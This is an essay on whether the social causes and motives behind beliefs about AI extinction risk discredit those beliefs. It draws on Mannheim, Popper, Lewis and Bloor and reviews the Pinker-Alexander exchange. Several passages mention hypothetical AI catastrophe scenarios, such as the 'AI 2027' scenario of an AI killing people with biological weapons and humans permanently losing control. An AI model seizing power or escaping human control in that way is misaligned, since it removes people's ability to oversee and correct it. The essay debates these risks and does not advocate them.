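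Campaigners who want the public to act may have their own reason to talk about dangers other than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about AI rises when people hear about harms close to home, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The study measured how people respond to messages, so it doesn't show which danger is largest.

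### A badly framed question with a true answer

Suppose an insurer in the 1870s wants to know which ships will sink because it has insured their cargo. It has no interest in the sailors and keeps no record of their deaths. This is an ugly way to think about shipwrecks, but if the insurer's clerk correctly works out that a certain ship will go down in the next storm, the sailors need to know it more than the insurer does. The sailors also have scurvy, which the clerk will never investigate, so they should stay off the ship and find somebody to study scurvy.

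Similarly, someone who thinks that transhumanists first asked about AI and extinction for bad reasons, and that companies repeat the question because it suits them, may still have to worry about the answer. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price replies along these lines to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. He asks why we shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them. He also discusses a *Washington Post* article that dismissed extinction as a hypothetical risk "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". On Laudan's distinction, a thought experiment may be a weak reason to accept a forecast but a good reason to start investigating it.

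Price's question does not tell a government how to divide its budget, so the critics of framing still have a case there. But framing can also affect the probabilities that Ball wanted to set aside. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse, even without superintelligence. Suppose a forecaster gives a rogue superintelligence a 0.04 chance of ending humanity, but nobody has asked her about a nuclear war that governments fail to prevent because AI has filled their information with errors. If she would give that a 0.03 chance, her total for catastrophes involving AI should be about 0.07, and the narrow question led her to underestimate the danger.

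## Whether origin-based critics undermine themselves

The commentator Richard Hanania, who doubts the case for AI doom, has suggested that arguments over IQ led people to imagine intelligence as a single scale that includes every species and machines. That would explain some people's fear of superintelligence without any reference to AI. In the same article, he says he already knew "two of the smartest anti-doomers alive" before he looked into the subject, and that talking to them changed his views quite a bit. A rationalist could just as easily attribute his calm to the people he knew.

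An argument from origins also applies to the person making it. Critics of AI safety have teachers, employers and friends who influence their beliefs too. If having social causes were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit theirs, including their belief that social causes discredit beliefs.

### Explaining everybody's views

Marxists had explained their opponents' thinking by class position but exempted their own. In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), the sociologist Karl Mannheim called this a special use of the concept of ideology. In the general use, people analyse every outlook in the same way, including their own. He thought this turned the unmasking of opponents into a sociology of knowledge.

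Mannheim argued that even if every outlook depends on a social position, some outlooks can be better than others. On his view, which he called "relationism", people can understand a claim about society only in relation to the position of whoever makes it, much as a drawing of a house makes sense once we know where the artist stood. Drawings of the front and the back can both be accurate, and someone who has both learns more than someone who has one. So a claim's origin does not refute it, but may show that it covers less than its author thought.

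The idea that people in different positions see different parts of the truth fits part of the AI dispute, since a labour lawyer and a computer-security engineer may each see a real danger that the other misses. It does not fit forecasts of a single event. Nadia's credence of 0.3 in a catastrophe and Tom's of 0.01 are conflicting estimates of the same event, and combining them requires deciding how reliable each person is.

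Mannheim hoped that intellectuals, who come from many classes and belong fully to none, could combine the partial views. Karl Popper answered in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that the people most convinced they have shed their prejudices are often the most prejudiced. His more serious charge was that such theories let people explain away all criticism. A psychoanalyst can attribute a patient's objections to repression, a Marxist can attribute an opponent's to class, and a sociologist of knowledge can attribute anyone's to their whole outlook. Popper thought this destroyed the basis of rational discussion, because the theorist no longer has to answer anyone.

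Both camps in the AI dispute are tempted to treat their opponents' replies as symptoms rather than arguments. A critic who thinks that rationalists are seeking salvation can hear every technical reply as more theology. On the other side, the podcast host Shapira, in *Top Cybersecurity Expert Calls AI Doomers “F\*\*king Stupid”*, says he documents how "AI doom denialists" argue. Calling people denialists implies that they refuse to face the facts, so whatever they say next can look like more denial.

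Popper thought that science is objective because scientists with different prejudices can criticise one another in public and repeat one another's tests, so it does not need unprejudiced scientists. On this account, the best question to ask about a biased group is whether its opponents can check its work.

### Bulverism

In a 1941 essay, the novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis gave the comic name "Bulverism" to the habit of dismissing opponents by explaining why they hold their views. He named it after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." Bulver grew up believing that he could skip refuting an opponent, assume the man was wrong and explain how he became so silly. Lewis held that a critic must show that a man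 is wrong before explaining what led him to the error.

Lewis's best example is a bank balance. If he says he has plenty of money in the bank, his friends may suspect wishful thinking, but they can find out whether he is right only by doing the sum. His wishes are relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong, because they may then explain the mistake.

*The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), Andrew Ng's letter in The Batch, comes close to Bulverism. Ng tries to explain why some people who know a lot about AI warn of extinction. He first describes their scenarios as based less on science than on science fiction, then turns to motives such as attracting investors and burdening competitors with regulation. His explanation is useful only if the fears are exaggerated, and motives cannot show that they are. Ng has founded and invested in AI companies himself, so a critic could explain his lack of alarm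 in the same way.

Lewis's rule is too strict for people who cannot do the sum themselves. If the bank is closed and Lewis's friends have only his word for his balance, they should trust it less when they learn that he always overestimates his savings, but they shouldn't conclude that the account is empty. Most people who read forecasts about AI can't check them either, so the forecasters' motives matter to them, but only as a reason to discount what the forecasters say.

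### Bloor's symmetry

Sociologists can also study the causes of beliefs without trying to discredit them. David Bloor, a sociologist of science at Edinburgh, set out rules for doing so in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), under the name of the Strong Programme:

1. Causality. The sociologist looks for the conditions that bring beliefs about.
2. Impartiality. She explains true beliefs as well as false ones, and successful beliefs as well as failures.
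3. Symmetry. She explains both by the same types of cause.
4. Reflexivity. Her explanations must apply to sociology itself.

A sociologist who followed these rules in studying the dispute over smoking would ask about the training, employers and rivals of both the tobacco industry's scientists and the epidemiologists. She would not explain the industry scientists' views by their salaries while explaining the epidemiologists' views by the facts.

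Bloor's rules also let him answer the objection that a socially caused theory of social causes refutes itself. The objection assumes that socially caused beliefs must be mistaken, which he denies. The Strong Programme doesn't debunk beliefs by explaining their social causes, so applying it to itself doesn't debunk it either. A critic who cites this kind of sociology to discredit AI safety, but not climate science or her own department, has abandoned the symmetry rule.

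Beliefs with the same types of cause can still differ in reliability. Suppose one thermometer works and another has its needle glued at 20 degrees. Physical causes explain both readings, but only the first would change if the room got colder. A sociologist who lists the salaries and friendships on both sides of a dispute, but not the evidence each side saw, cannot tell whether either side is like the glued needle. To find out, she has to ask what each side would have believed if the facts had been different.

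### Global and local premises

Lewis argued that if Freudians and Marxists thought all beliefs were tainted at the source, Freudianism and Marxism were tainted too. If they thought only some were, they had to say which ones and how they could tell.

A global premise, that social causes undermine every belief, defeats itself because anyone who accepts it must give it up along with everything else. A weaker version, that social causes make every belief slightly less certain, is consistent but gives the critic no advantage, because she has to discount her own view as well. A local premise holds that a particular condition makes beliefs unreliable, so a critic can use it against others without undermining her own view, provided that her view was not formed under the same condition.

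A critic who relies on a local premise has to show that her opponent meets the condition it names, that she herself does not, and that meeting it leads to error. She can't assume along the way that she is right about the disputed question, as she would if she called rationalists unreliable because they believe in AI doom. She could instead claim that they rarely publish their failed predictions, which outsiders can check, both for rationalists and for her own circle.

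Marshall's worry in Talking Points Memo is local, since he objects to particular ideas he finds absurd. Newport's is also local. He says people in rationalist circles regard anyone who doubts the rapid progress of AI as uninformed. If so, their agreement is weak evidence, but he would also have to ask whether sceptical academics regard a colleague who says she fears extinction as uninformed. If they do, their agreement is weak evidence too.

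In his Prospect article, Philip Ball wavers between the two kinds of premise. He complains, fairly, that journalists hardly examined where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. But he also writes that "we have been groomed for years" to respond to such claims with awe. If the industry has groomed everyone, it has groomed Ball too, and he needs to explain how he noticed. He could say that he works outside the industry, but that would limit the premise to people who depend on AI companies for their information, including some of the calm voices.

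### Who gains from calm

As Singal noted, Jensen Huang of Nvidia has an obvious interest in calm. Suppose a listener puts the probability that there are good grounds for alarm at 0.3. She also thinks the head of a chipmaker would call for calm with probability 0.9 if there were good grounds for alarm and 0.95 if there were not. Hearing Huang call for calm should lower her probability only to about 0.29. If he warned of danger instead, it should rise to about 0.46, because he would be speaking against his interest.

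The Chinese government was another of Newport's calm voices. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira links to a report that China rejected Amodei's call to slow AI development. A government trying to catch up has reason to reject that call whether or not the danger is real.

Money also funds reassurance about AI. Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen have helped fund, backs politicians who favour light regulation. Its advertisements are therefore poor evidence about the danger of AI, though a bill it opposes may still be bad. According to a *New York Times* headline that Shapira cites, Brockman has backed out of a second donation of $25 million. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may just have found the donation embarrassing.

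Academic and professional fields compete for attention too. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who found the kill switch for the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, argues that AI doomers are warping the priorities of cybersecurity. His field loses out if money goes to preventing a superintelligence that he thinks is physically impossible. He may also know better than most people where the money would do more good. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes an "identity-based conflict" between people most concerned about AI's existing harms and people most concerned about possible future ones. Once an opinion marks a person as a member of either group, she may lose friends if she changes her mind.

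Political loyalty has also become a cause of disbelief. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes posts in which Trump says that people who warn about AI are the same people who warned about climate change, and that they are working for people who do not have America's interests at heart. A supporter may call the warnings a hoax without examining them, and an opponent may believe them only because Trump does not. Trump's own position is also less reassuring than it sounds, because his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president implies that AI does need a guardrail.

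The wish not to be frightened is the hardest of these causes to establish. The commentator Andrew Doyle suggests a related one, that people tired of climate activists will have a "natural instinct" to dismiss warnings about AI. He mentions an ecology professor who predicted that no humans would be left by 2026. Discounting a forecaster who has been badly wrong is sensible, but the professor's failed prediction is not evidence about Geoffrey Hinton's reliability. The instinct is therefore off-track when it leads people to treat everyone with a gloomy forecast as one source.

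None of these interests shows that AI is dangerous. Huang would want people to stay calm about a harmless technology too.

### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander began arguing about this in public in September 2026, but Pinker's complaint was older. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that the people worried about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He describes the habit as starting from a few assumptions and reasoning abstractly from them, adding one dubious assumption after another. Readers can check an argument for this habit, but the remark about membership only concerns whom the arguers know.

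On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, with stakes of $5,000 against $1,000. He wrote that Pinker had said, or boosted others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. If that is accurate, the first charge resembles the one Bulver's mother made against her husband, that he held his view because he was a man.

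Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, calling such debates a spectator sport. He apologised for any offence but said that he had never called Alexander names. He stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are preposterous, starting with the one in which an AI turns our bodies into paperclips. He distinguished attacking an idea from attacking a person, and suggested that Alexander was taking criticism of the claims personally. The two accounts do not strictly conflict, because Pinker denied insulting Alexander, while Alexander had complained about insults to a group.

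Pinker made concessions too. ITHome's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, says he admitted underestimating how capable language models would become and how reckless AI companies would be. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the AI race came from the community that had warned about it. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled agents seriously, and favours careful engineering under independent oversight.

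In his reply, Alexander promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and impugn his honour afterwards, and he called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. That accusation is about Pinker's conduct and would not explain why he doubts the danger. Alexander had once given calmer advice, recorded in Stafforini's *Steven Pinker*. He told readers to treat Pinker as a black box that produces ideas for them to evaluate, and not to worry about whether to respect him. That is good advice when readers are able to evaluate the arguments.

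Pinker argued that intelligence is not one quantity, and that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. Alexander replies partly by citing an earlier prediction of Pinker's. By 2022 Gary Marcus, another sceptic, had noticed that language models could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would solve such problems and, by his account, Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 solved them easily. This is a legitimate argument about the source, because it tests Pinker's reliability on the question in dispute. It does not bear on his claim that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.

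Alexander also cites research in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given benchmark. He mentions a spoof paper from 2017 which argued that machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions, though a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. The research is good evidence that abilities improve together from one model to the next, at least the abilities that people have written tests for. It also makes Hanania's story about IQ less useful, because people can look at the scores whatever first made them think of intelligence as a scale. (Alexander says that Pinker has ably defended the idea of general intelligence in humans, so on Hanania's story Pinker should have been an early doomer.) But a system that scores well on everything would still have to run an experiment to learn whether a drug works.

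Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, returned to the subject in November and criticized "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander and his co-authors gave 2027 as their most likely year, which was then about six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, the killing takes place in mid-2030. Pinker also reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice, quotes Pinker's phrase for such figures, "moods with decimal points". Its Rand also observes that both men think the technology dangerous and want governments to regulate it.

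Pinker and Alexander have both taken public positions, which gives each a reason not to back down. Pinker expressed his scepticism in his popular 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and Alexander put his name to "AI 2027". A reader who knows only that Pinker is calm and Alexander is worried has therefore learned very little about AI risk.

### When both sides have an explanation

Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 0.1 that people will permanently lose control of AI. She thinks the alarmed experts' testimony would multiply the odds by four and the calm experts' testimony would divide them by four. She then hears explanations of why each group would have said what it did whatever the facts. The right-hand column adds evidence that does not depend on either group and is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

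| Whose word she counts | Credence without other evidence | Credence with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Only the alarmed | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Only the calm | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Discrediting both groups leaves her where she would have been if she had trusted both. Discrediting only one changes her credence a lot, so a critic who examines one side's motives and ignores the other's can mislead her even if everything he says is true. When the two explanations cancel, her credence returns to 0.1, or to 0.25 if she has the other evidence. It does not go to 0.5, as people sometimes assume when they say that both sides are biased and so nobody knows.

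The explanations cancel out exactly only because the two groups' words carried equal weight and she discounted both completely. In practice, the head of a chipmaker has a much more obvious motive than a retired professor, so she would do better to discount people individually than by camp.

The evidence that remains once we set aside the two men's reputations also differs from premise to premise. Alexander has the stronger argument about whether AI systems will go on improving, because anyone can compare GPT-3 with GPT-6. Pinker has a point about the permanent loss of control that does not depend on his temperament. According to Robbins, he argues that we are protected because AI systems depend on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. A reader can check Pinker's premise today by finding out how many people it takes to keep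 a data centre running, but has to rely on a forecast of what those people will do to judge Alexander's.
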